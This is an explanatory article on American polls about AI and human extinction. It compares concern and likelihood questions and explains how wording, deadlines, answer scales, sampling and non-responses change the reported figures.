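# Worry about AI extinction and belief that it is likely: what American surveys show

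## The two questions pollsters ask about AI and human extinction

American pollsters regularly ask the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out the human race. The worry is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control. Some pollsters ask how concerned people are about extinction from AI, while others ask how likely they think it is. The two questions often produce results that seem very different.

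According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI. The two pollsters asked different questions of different samples, worded the outcome differently, and polled almost four months apart, so the 46-point difference is not a reliable measure of how many Americans worry about something they do not expect.

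Even if the same people had answered both questions, the gap between the share concerned and the share calling extinction likely would not establish what share were concerned without calling it likely. That share would be 46% if everyone who called extinction likely was also concerned, and 73% if none of them was. The totals are consistent with any figure in that range.

People use both numbers as evidence about public alarm, and a campaigner citing 73% and a sceptic citing 27% can be equally honest. The question is how much each kind of answer shows about how alarmed Americans are.

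### One example of each

A concern question measures how worried people are about AI ending humanity. On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% were not sure.

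In a likelihood question, pollsters ask people how likely they think it is that AI will end humanity. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future". One was "AI will destroy humanity", which 20% thought very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely and 14% not likely at all.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research, distinguishes what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. A likelihood question is meant to measure what people think, while a concern question is meant more to measure how they feel, although their answers can easily also reflect how likely they think extinction is.

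The word "concerned" also appears in questions that aren't about extinction. In June 2026, 52% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Someone worried only about jobs or privacy could give that answer, so it doesn't measure worry about extinction.

### What varies from one question to the next

Pollsters describe the outcome in different ways. "The end of the human race on Earth" means nobody is left alive. "Destroy humanity" probably means the same to most people, but a respondent could also apply it to the collapse of civilisation. Quinnipiac's "threaten human survival" is broader, since something can threaten survival without causing extinction. YouGov has also varied the cause by asking about "a technology" ending the human race, which includes nuclear weapons as well as AI.

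The verb also matters, because a person can be quite sure that AI will not end humanity and still agree that it could. Quinnipiac used the phrase "could potentially threaten", which commits a respondent to very little. The Yahoo/YouGov survey used the prediction that AI "will" destroy humanity, and agreeing that this is likely is a much stronger statement.

Some likelihood questions set a deadline. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), for example, asked about extinction within 10 years and, separately, within 50. The Yahoo/YouGov question set none, so a respondent who expected catastrophe in the year 3000 could truthfully answer "very likely". YouGov's concern question has no deadline either, and people can be concerned about something without having a date in mind.

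Most of these polls use a verbal scale, a set of worded answers with no numbers attached, and the wording varies between pollsters. Rethink Priorities offered both "slightly likely" and "moderately likely", and its headline figures count only people who chose "moderately likely" or something stronger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could comfortably answer "slightly likely" on that scale and would be left out of the headline figure. On the Yahoo/YouGov scale, the same person has to choose between "somewhat likely" and "not very likely", and that choice determines whether they are counted as thinking extinction is likely. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking for a probability from 0 to 100 percent.

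Finally, pollsters differ in how they treat people who have no opinion. Yahoo/YouGov reported no "not sure" answers to its likelihood question, with 53% answering likely and 47% unlikely. YouGov's concern question did allow "not sure", and 13% chose it. Those people count in the total, so they lower the share concerned. Without them, the 46% who were concerned in April 2023 would become about 53%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) follows the common practice of keeping "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in the total. A comparison between a poll that offers "not sure" and one that does not is therefore off by several points, even if opinion is the same in both.

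### Samples, weights and margins

In a probability sample, the pollster chooses at random whom to contact. According to AP-NORC's *June 2026 Methodology* (2026), the pollster draws households for a standing panel at random from a list covering about 97% of the US household population, and each household on the list has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), a computer generates random phone numbers, and live interviewers call landlines and cell phones.

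YouGov uses an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. For a second poll in April 2023, it drew a random sample of Americans from a large Census Bureau survey and picked panel members to match it. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to reflect the make-up of the country.

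Pollsters weight their results however they recruit respondents. If young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the population, each young man's answer counts for more. AP-NORC's *May 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote as the characteristics it adjusts for. Weighting can only correct for characteristics the pollster has measured. This limit raises a persistent doubt about opt-in panels, since people who take online surveys for fun or money may differ from their neighbours in ways the census doesn't record.

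Such a bias could run in either direction on questions about AI. In YouGov's second poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. A panel with too many frequent AI users might therefore overstate concern. However, Rethink Priorities found that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI, and weighting its sample by internet use barely changed the estimates. Probability samples have this problem too, because most of the people a pollster approaches never take part. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%.

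The margin of error shows how far a poll's result might be from the true figure because of chance in sampling. For a simple random sample of *n* people, it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level. By that formula, Annenberg's sample of 1,320 adults would have a margin of 2.7 percentage points. But weighting makes estimates more variable, and pollsters measure the increase with a "design effect", which was 1.67 for this survey. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives the published margin of about 3.5 points. Margins are wider for subgroups, such as independents in AP-NORC's July survey, whose margin was 8.2 points compared with 3.7 for the whole sample. For an opt-in panel, the calculation treats the sample as if it were random, so the published margin is best read as a minimum.

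The margin of sampling error doesn't cover errors that come from the question itself. The small print of a Fox News poll on AI includes a warning that question wording and order can influence results. The 46-point gap between Quinnipiac's figure and Jain's is far larger than any margin of sampling error, so most of it must have other causes.

Headlines usually report the combined share of people who chose the top two answers. Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, two groups that may have little in common. The combined share can also differ slightly from the sum of the published figures, because pollsters may add the shares before rounding them. Yahoo/YouGov, for example, reported 20% and 34% with a total of 53%.

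Finally, the polls sample different populations. Quinnipiac's September figure describes all adults, while Jain's describes registered voters, which excludes non-citizens and citizens who have not registered. Some pollsters rely on respondents to say whether they are registered, as the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) did in July, while others, including Fox News, draw names from voter files. Registered voters are older on average than all adults, and older adults are much less concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's second poll in April 2023 found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about it, against 30% of those 65 and over. A sample of registered voters will therefore tend to show a little less concern than a sample of all adults, probably by no more than a few points.

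### How extinction became a polling subject

Early American polls on AI were mostly about topics other than extinction. A list kept by the research group AI Impacts includes a 2021 Pew survey on whether AI in daily life made people excited or concerned, and a 2022 poll by Harris and the non-profit research organisation MITRE on regulation and malicious use. Threats to humanity came up occasionally, as in a Monmouth University poll of January 2023.

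Pollsters began asking regularly about extinction that spring. YouGov's poll of 3 April was a quick response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders asked researchers to pause certain large-scale AI projects for at least six months. The poll had three questions. The last was about the end of the human race, and it followed questions on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether respondents supported a pause. The pause question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

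Readers reasonably complained that this order might have primed people to worry. YouGov addressed much of the criticism in a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It dropped the question about superhuman intelligence, moved the pause to later in the survey, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. It also skipped the concern question for the 10% who had already called extinction by AI impossible. The result hardly changed: 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totaling 46%. YouGov had changed several things at once, so some of the effects may have cancelled out, but the match suggests that the first result was not simply a product of the questions before it. Rethink Priorities ran a survey later the same month, partly to see whether different wording would produce similar findings.

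YouGov has kept asking its question, which makes it possible to follow change even where the meaning of any single result is open to dispute. YouGov (2025) reported that the share concerned about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by YouGov in September 2026, reported that concern among liberals stood at 61%, up from 42% in 2023. Concern among conservatives barely changed over the same period, going from 45% to 44%.

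The subject returned to the news that September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on the 8th and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher who had been Coxon's colleague put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

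Polls followed almost at once. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported one in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. "Risk" is ambiguous here, because people use it for both the chance of a bad outcome and its severity. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which falls well short of extinction. YouGov conducted the polling for *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) on 18–21 September. Quinnipiac published its 73% figure on 30 September, in a release that opened by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

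Jain's 27% comes from a poll that ended on 3 June, before any of this. Some of the gap between the two figures may therefore be due to a frightening month, though it is hard to say how much. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September on a more general question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

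## What answers about concern measure

When people tell YouGov that they are "somewhat concerned" about AI ending the human race, they may mean that they think it could well happen, that it would be terrible if it did, whatever the odds, or that they feel anxious about it. Elsey and Moss (2023) raised these three possibilities soon after YouGov's first poll, in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, their report on the Rethink Priorities survey. Some people may have meant a mixture.

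Two people who both put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand could answer at opposite ends of YouGov's scale of concern. One might say "not at all concerned" because the chance is small, and the other "very concerned" because everyone would die. Someone who puts the chance at one in two would probably also answer "very concerned", and the published results would not distinguish that person from the second.

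The rest of YouGov's wording is also open to interpretation. "How concerned, if at all" is fair to sceptics because it makes "not at all" an easy answer. But "about the possibility that" implies that extinction is possible. People who think it is impossible have to choose "not at all concerned", the same answer as people who think it is possible but too remote to worry about. "AI will cause" covers both an AI system that escapes human control and a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus.

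### How much the odds matter to people

Extinction comes last among the harms from AI in a spring 2026 survey, though it should come first if most people used "concerned" to mean only that an outcome would be bad. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about 15 other possible results of AI, showing each respondent a random ten. The share who were very concerned was 63% for misleading deepfakes, 54% for the erosion of privacy, 45% for the replacement of human jobs and 37% for the reinforcement of societal biases, the lowest of the 15. It was 18% for the end of the human race. When the "somewhat concerned" are included, extinction reaches 45% and every other item reaches at least 65%.

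Few people can believe that a decrease in face-to-face conversation, which made 47% very concerned, is worse than everybody dying. Respondents must also be considering how likely each outcome is, or perhaps how soon it might arrive. So most people can't be using "concerned" to mean only "that would be awful", although some may well be.

People are not simply reporting probabilities either. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. "A technology" includes nuclear weapons as well as AI, so extinction by some technology must be at least as likely as extinction by AI. Yet about a month later, 45% were concerned about AI. Chance could explain the four-point difference between these samples, but if people were reporting probabilities, the figure for technology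 should have been clearly higher.

YouGov had found something similar in its second poll of April 2023, in which slightly more people were concerned about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending for any reason. It called this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. But the answers are mistaken only if people meant "I think this is likely" when they said they were concerned. If they were describing a feeling, they made no mistake, because a named threat can easily be more frightening than an abstract one.

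### The YouGov series from 2023 to 2026

An ambiguous question is less of a problem for measuring a trend than for interpreting a single result, as long as people keep interpreting the question the same way. The table begins with YouGov's April 2023 poll and its November 2023 repeat. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, a summary of YouGov's results, and the 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). All figures are percentages, and a dash means the article reporting the poll gave no figure.

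| Date | Sample | Very | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all | Not sure | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19 | 27 | 23 | 17 | 13 | 46 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 11 | 43 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | – | – | – | 36 |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 37 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16 | 27 | – | – | – | 43 |
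| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 18 | 45 |

Concern fell by ten points, to 36%, between April 2023 and the end of 2024, and by spring 2026 it had returned to roughly its starting level. With samples of about 1,100, two polls have to differ by five or six points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop was well above that threshold, but the rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 only just met it. Depending on its starting date, an article could accurately report rising concern since March 2025 or little change since April 2023.

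The share who were not sure rose from 11% in November 2023 to 18% in spring 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who were concerned rose from about 48% to about 55%. The combined share in the table rose by only two points over the same period because more people were not sure. It isn't clear why uncertainty grew while AI became more familiar.

According to MarketingProfs, 49% of people in the late 2024 poll who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. That counts against the idea that people worry about extinction only because they know nothing about AI, although people may misjudge how much they know.

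By September 2026 the question had started to divide people politically. Since 2023, YouGov's figure for concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. The liberal rise is too large to be chance in polls of the usual size. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and concern among moderates hasn't changed, the rise would add about five points to the national figure, bringing it to roughly half of all adults.

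Liberals may have become more convinced than conservatives that AI could kill everyone. But they may also have come to dislike AI more in general, and people who dislike AI have a reason to choose the more worried answer to almost any question about it. The party divide was also wide on a question that wasn't about extinction. In a YouGov poll later that month, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Some of the liberal rise on extinction is therefore probably part of a broader change of mood, which a concern question can't separate from a stronger belief that AI could kill everyone.

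### What "could potentially threaten" adds

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about a much weaker claim, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of the respondents, 73% were very or somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

Nuclear weapons have threatened human survival for decades without ending it. Someone who expects AI to be similarly dangerous but probably kept under control has good reason to tell Quinnipiac they are concerned, and could still tell YouGov they are "not very concerned". The two questions differ a little less than their verbs suggest, because YouGov also hedges by asking about "the possibility that" AI will end the human race.

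Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45% from spring 2026. Part of the difference is due to people without an opinion, who made up 18% of YouGov's sample and only about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Without them, YouGov's figure is about 55% and Quinnipiac's about 74%, a gap of roughly 20 points. That gap could come from the wording, the alarming news of September, or the fact that Quinnipiac's respondents spoke to an interviewer while YouGov's filled in an online form.

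The news is unlikely to explain the whole gap. YouGov's September figure for liberals, the more worried side, was 61%, 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole public. This comparison is imperfect, since YouGov may have done its interviews before the worst of the news. A proper test would give each wording to a random half of the same sample. Without one, it seems likely that the weaker wording added several points, and perhaps a good deal more.

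Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Many people were probably concerned about both, so the share who worry about AI acting on its own may be higher than 33%. The answers suggest that a large part of the 73% had misuse in mind at least as much as the loss of control that safety researchers warn about. The 73% figure therefore doesn't establish that the public fears rogue AI.

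### Counting only the very concerned

The combined share measures how widespread concern is. The share who are very concerned is a better guide to how strongly people feel, and headlines based on the two figures are very different.

Counting only people who are "very concerned" gives much lower figures. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI would end humanity, but only one in five were very concerned. The spring 2026 figure drops from 45% to 18%, and Quinnipiac's drops from 73% to 38%, from a large majority to a sizeable minority. The figure for the question about "a technology" drops from 41% to 14%.

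Counting this way also changes the trend. In the four YouGov polls that have a figure for it, the share of Americans who were very concerned about AI causing human extinction was 19%, 18%, 16% and 18%. That share hardly changed, even though AI systems improved greatly between the first poll and the last.

The gap between the two pollsters is larger in relative terms among people who are very concerned, since Quinnipiac's 38% is more than double YouGov's 18%. Of the people who were concerned at all, 52% were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, compared with 40% in YouGov's. This is slightly surprising, because Quinnipiac's weaker claim might have been expected to add mostly people who were only "somewhat concerned". One explanation is that people find it easier to feel strongly about a claim they fully accept. Someone who doubts that AI *will* end humanity might have no doubt that it *could*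 be a threat, and so might move two steps up the scale. Speaking to an interviewer, or a month of frightening headlines, could also have pushed people towards the stronger answer.

Even "very concerned" is an easy answer for respondents to give, because it commits them to nothing and they can say it about any number of things. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, it was the most common response to all 15 of the other harms.

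### Concern when asked, and worry in daily life

In the Rethink Priorities survey of April 2023, Elsey and Moss tried to measure anxiety separately by asking people how much they worried from day to day about harm from AI to themselves or to society. They estimated that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

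YouGov's 46% dates from the same month. The everyday-worry question covered every negative effect of AI, including lost jobs and fake videos, so anyone who regularly worried about extinction should have counted as worried. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more. If both surveys described the public accurately, at least 18% of adults, or about two in five of those YouGov counted as concerned, were concerned about extinction when YouGov raised it but didn't worry much about AI from day to day.

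The real proportion is probably higher, because much of the everyday worry seems to have been about other things. Elsey and Moss used a regression to see which beliefs went with worry, holding constant the other beliefs and characteristics such as age and income. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was the strongest predictor. Expecting extinction within 50 years was a weaker one, and expecting AI to become more intelligent than people was weaker still. They suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may dwell on it more because they can do something about it. They also acknowledged that the question about harm and good may have been the strongest predictor because it covers every kind of complaint about AI.

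These results don't show that stated concern is insincere. Elsey and Moss had no figures for how much people worry about other issues, and it's possible that 72% would also say they worry little or not at all about nuclear war. Most people get through the day without thinking about heart disease, but would still be right to say that it concerns them. The everyday-worry figures do rule out the possibility that nearly half the country was living in active fear of AI in 2023. Elsey and Moss warned that further events and media coverage could change this, and there has been a great deal of both since.

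The closest question in YouGov's spring 2026 survey let people choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list. 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned", but 23% chose "scared". Again, about twice as many people said they were concerned as reported a stronger emotion.

Among adults aged 65 and over, 53% chose "concerned" from that list, compared with 39% of adults under 30. YouGov found the reverse for extinction in April 2023, when the young were twice as likely as the old to be concerned. The age pattern on extinction may have changed in the three years between the two results. If it has not, the Americans most uneasy about AI in general are not the ones most concerned that it will kill everyone, and a poll about general unease is poor evidence of concern about extinction.

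## What answers about likelihood measure, and how the deadline changes them

An answer of "likely" means little until a reader knows how much time the question allows and what other answers people could choose. Likelihood questions can therefore seem more precise than they are, because, unlike concern questions, they are meant to measure belief without feeling. In polls of American adults between 7 and 14 April 2023, the share who thought extinction from AI was at least moderately or somewhat likely was 9%, 22% or 44%, depending on the poll. The public can't have changed its mind that quickly. The 9% figure was for extinction within 10 years and the 22% figure was for extinction within 50 years, while the question that produced the 44% figure had no deadline.

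### Ten years, fifty years and no deadline

The two lower figures come from the same 2,444 people. Elsey and Moss asked them how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction in the next 10 years and, separately, in the next 50. Both figures count answers of "moderately likely" or higher. About nine in ten adults fell below that level for the 10-year period, and nearly eight in ten did for the 50-year period. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

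Extinction within 10 years would also be extinction within 50, so a consistent person rates extinction within 50 years as at least as likely as extinction within 10. If everyone answered consistently, 13% of adults thought extinction was at most slightly likely within 10 years but at least moderately likely within 50.

A person's answer can change with the deadline even if their view of AI stays the same. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 0.5% chance of ending humanity in any given year, provided it hasn't done so already. The chance that it happens within *T* years is then 1 − 0.995^*T*, which is about 5% for 10 years, 22% for 50 and 39% for 100. It passes 50% after about 140 years, and with no deadline it approaches certainty. This person could reasonably choose "slightly likely" for the next decade and "very likely" when the question has no deadline.

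Few respondents do this calculation, and many people who take the danger seriously don't think it is spread evenly over time. Someone might believe that humanity will either lose control of AI by 2070 or learn to control it for good. That person would give much the same answer for 50 years as for 500. If someone thinks dangerous AI is a century away, their answer to the 50-year question shows almost nothing about how dangerous they expect it to be.

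YouGov's 44% is twice Elsey and Moss's 50-year figure, but the lack of a deadline in YouGov's question may not explain all of the difference. The lowest answer YouGov counted was "somewhat likely", which many people would find easier to choose than "moderately likely".

The rise from 9% to 22% is better evidence that deadlines matter, because the same people rated the same outcome on the same scale. But people who see both questions can tell that the periods differ, and may change their second answer because they think a different one is expected. The difference might be smaller if each person saw only one deadline.

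Embarrassment could also affect the answers. Elsey and Moss thought some people might understate the danger for fear of seeming unhinged, while others might overstate it for fear of seeming naive. To check, they asked respondents what share of the population would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are more candid about others' opinions than about their own. Most (64%) guessed 20% or less. Elsey and Moss fitted a curve to the grouped answers and estimated that the average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% of respondents who held that view themselves.

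That could mean that some people privately expect extinction but won't admit it, or that people overestimate how many others expect it. Elsey and Moss had no way to tell which. Even if the average guess were right, fewer than one in five adults would have thought extinction moderately likely within a decade.

### How firmly people hold these views

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity "at some point in the future". All respondents also rated four other predictions on the same scale. Figures in the table are percentages.

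| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Combined share | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will continue to improve, but never surpass human intelligence | 22 | 39 | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| AI will match humans at every intellectual task | 22 | 42 | 64 | 26 | 10 |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like curing cancer | 15 | 45 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
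| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25 | 38 | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20 | 34 | 53 | 32 | 14 |

A majority of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and a majority thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have given both answers. The overlap could be as high as 53%, and it would be about 32% if the two answers were independent.

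Those people's answers could be consistent, because AI could destroy humanity without being cleverer than people, for example if governments gave it control of nuclear weapons and it malfunctioned. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% of respondents called it likely both that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it and that it will never surpass human intelligence. Those two answers are harder to reconcile.

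One explanation is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they are given. Majorities called all five predictions likely, although some are hopeful and others dire. The five shares add up to 301%, so respondents called about three of the five likely on average.

A comparison with 2023 also suggests acquiescence. That year, Elsey and Moss found that 67% of adults thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least moderately likely to become so eventually. Two and a half years later, after rapid progress in AI, 61% told Yahoo/YouGov that it would probably never happen. It seems more plausible that many people agree with either statement when a pollster offers it than that the public became so much more sceptical. The Yahoo/YouGov wording may also have raised the 61% figure, because the prediction began with "AI will continue to improve" and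 some people may have been agreeing with that part.

This doesn't prove that people were agreeing out of habit. Someone who thinks the future of AI is very uncertain might give each of two incompatible outcomes a 40% chance and call both "somewhat likely". Respondents also distinguished between the predictions to some extent. Destruction had the lowest combined share, and more people chose "not likely at all" for it than for any other prediction. A pollster could test for acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that AI will *not* destroy humanity. If 53% of one half called destruction likely and 60% of the other half called the opposite likely, habit would be a good explanation for part of the result.

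People without an opinion probably contributed too. Immediately before the five predictions, Yahoo/YouGov asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, and 13% were not sure. The results for the predictions include no "not sure" answers, so many of those people presumably picked a side. If all of them had chosen "somewhat likely", only 40% of the sample would actually have thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. That is an extreme case, but many people do choose "not sure" when they can. In a 2018 Brookings survey listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents were not sure how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years.

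Answers to the question about AI's effect on humanity also show how weak a claim "likely" can be. Only 47% of respondents expected a mostly negative effect, while 29% expected equal amounts of good and bad and 10% expected a mostly positive effect. So at least 6% of the sample called the destruction of humanity likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. If they answered carefully, most of them can't have meant that destruction was more likely than not.

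They may also have understood "destroy" loosely. In *AI can do a lot of things*, an Android Central column about the poll, Jerry Hildenbrand wrote that he would have given mostly the same answers as the majority. But the "fall of humanity" he described was mainly a society overwhelmed by scams and fakery, and he was unsure whether killer robots would play any part. Someone who imagines that outcome could call the destruction of humanity likely while expecting most people to survive.

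### What "likely" means in numbers

Psychologists have often asked people to put numbers on words such as "likely" and "possible". The typical figure for "likely" is around 70%, but answers vary widely, and even more so for vaguer phrases. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

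The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to avoid this problem by defining "likely" as a chance of at least 66%, but many readers still take the word to mean a lower chance. Pollsters who use a verbal scale usually don't define its terms.

People also tend to attach a lower number to the same word when the event is rare, so a "likely" snowfall in October suggests a smaller chance than a "likely" snowfall in January. Humans have never gone extinct, so some respondents may call extinction "somewhat likely" at odds too low for them to say the same of rain. If so, the 53% includes people who put the chance at 20% or even 10%, but the published results can't show how many.

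The meaning of an answer also depends on the other options offered. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters about whether AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event". AI Impacts gives the results as 28% extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely. Voters who thought a catastrophe unlikely but possible had no option that fit; the closest was "somewhat likely". An article could accurately report either that 86% thought a catastrophe at least somewhat likely or that 53% thought it very or extremely likely.

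Elsey and Moss's scale has the opposite effect, because answers of "only slightly likely" don't count as likely. On their question about AI becoming more intelligent than people, 15% chose that answer. Counting them would have raised the share calling it likely from about two-thirds to more than four-fifths.

Their figures for extinction would rise in the same way, so the 22% is best read as the share who thought there was a substantial possibility of extinction within 50 years. Jain's 27% is just as hard to interpret without the deadline and the full scale, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with Yahoo/YouGov's 53%.

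### Rating a risk

Some pollsters ask people to rate a risk, which isn't quite the same as asking how likely it is. On 13–15 September 2026, the London company Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so gave some other answer or had no opinion.

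People judge a risk by its severity as well as its likelihood. Most passengers would call a 2% chance of a plane crash an enormous risk and refuse to board, even though they would agree that the plane would probably land safely. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 2% could tell Public First that the risk is significant and tell Yahoo/YouGov that the outcome is "not very likely".

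The 63% who saw at least a moderate risk therefore don't show how many people expect AI to destroy humanity. Of the three answers in that total, only "almost certain" is clearly about likelihood. The share who chose it, 17%, is close to the 20% who told Yahoo/YouGov that the destruction of humanity was "very likely". The other two answers combine likelihood with severity, as answers to a concern question often do. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) treats the total as a measure of fear, but people can rate a risk as moderate without being afraid of it.

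Taken literally, 17% would still mean that more than 40 million American adults were almost sure that AI would destroy humanity. Some respondents probably meant it. Others may have picked the strongest answer to show that they were alarmed or angry with AI companies. The poll also took place within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when the news was full of warnings about extinction.

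Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump. But Landymore reported that the two groups were evenly split among those who were "almost certain". If so, nearly all of the ten-point difference comes from people who called the risk significant or moderate. Those answers are vaguer, and a person's general attitude to AI could easily affect which of them they choose.

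### Questions that name a century

In an American poll in March 2023, Public First asked 2,052 people about the risk that an advanced AI would cause human extinction "in the next hundred years". Respondents chose from six percentages, and the median answer was 1%, the third-lowest option, according to AI Impacts.

Public First also asked people who had put the risk below 1% why they had done so. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy human civilisation. That is a good reason if they expected the other disaster to happen first. Otherwise it only shows that they thought AI was less dangerous than the other threat, and they could still have thought it very dangerous.

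Elsey and Moss reported the share of people above a threshold, while Public First reported the middle answer, which was 1%. Both results could be accurate if about a fifth of people thought extinction a substantial possibility while most thought it very unlikely. The deadlines don't seem to explain the low median, because Public First asked about a hundred years, twice as long as Elsey and Moss's longer period, and a longer deadline alone would be expected to increase belief in extinction.

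Another survey suggests that the answer format can matter more than the deadline. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction by 2100, 77 years away. The median was 15%, even though the period was shorter than Public First's. Public First's list of options, which had at least two answers below 1%, may have made small numbers seem more normal.

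Public First's March poll included two questions about dangers over the next 50 years. Of the respondents, 56% were worried about AI, and half as many, 28%, thought there was a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown in human civilisation. Some people were no doubt worried about lesser harms, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that concern would often remain more common than belief in a catastrophe even if pollsters always gave both questions the same deadline.

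### Comparing AI with other causes

A pollster can avoid both deadlines and verbal scales by asking which cause of extinction is most likely. When Elsey and Moss did this, 42% of adults chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Climate change came second, and asteroid impacts and pandemics also ranked above AI. A few days earlier, YouGov had asked people to rate each cause separately. AI also ranked below nuclear weapons and asteroids in that survey, but above alien invasions and infertility.

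Many more people took extinction from AI seriously than the 4% who chose AI as the most likely cause. In the same survey, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least 18% of adults thought this but did not choose AI as the most likely cause. Most of them presumably thought something else, probably nuclear war, was even more likely to kill everyone.

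## Percentage estimates, and how one set of beliefs produces both results

Asking people for a percentage avoids having to guess what they mean by "likely". On 2–3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From 2,407 responses, it estimated a mean of 26%, a median of 15% and a most common answer of about 1%.

A journalist could accurately report that Americans on average put the chance of extinction at one in four, that half of Americans put it at 15% or less, or that the most common answer is close to zero.

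### Why the mean, the median and the most common answer differ

Answers could range from 0% to 100%, and in this survey their distribution was skewed. Many were at or near zero, with an estimated 13% of adults answering exactly 0%, and the rest were spread over a long range above.

The median depends on how many people answered above and below it, not on how far above or below, so an answer of 100% raises it no more than an answer of 16%. The mean depends on the size of every answer, so very high answers raise it more. Most answers are low and none can go below 0%, so no answer can be low enough to offset the very high ones.

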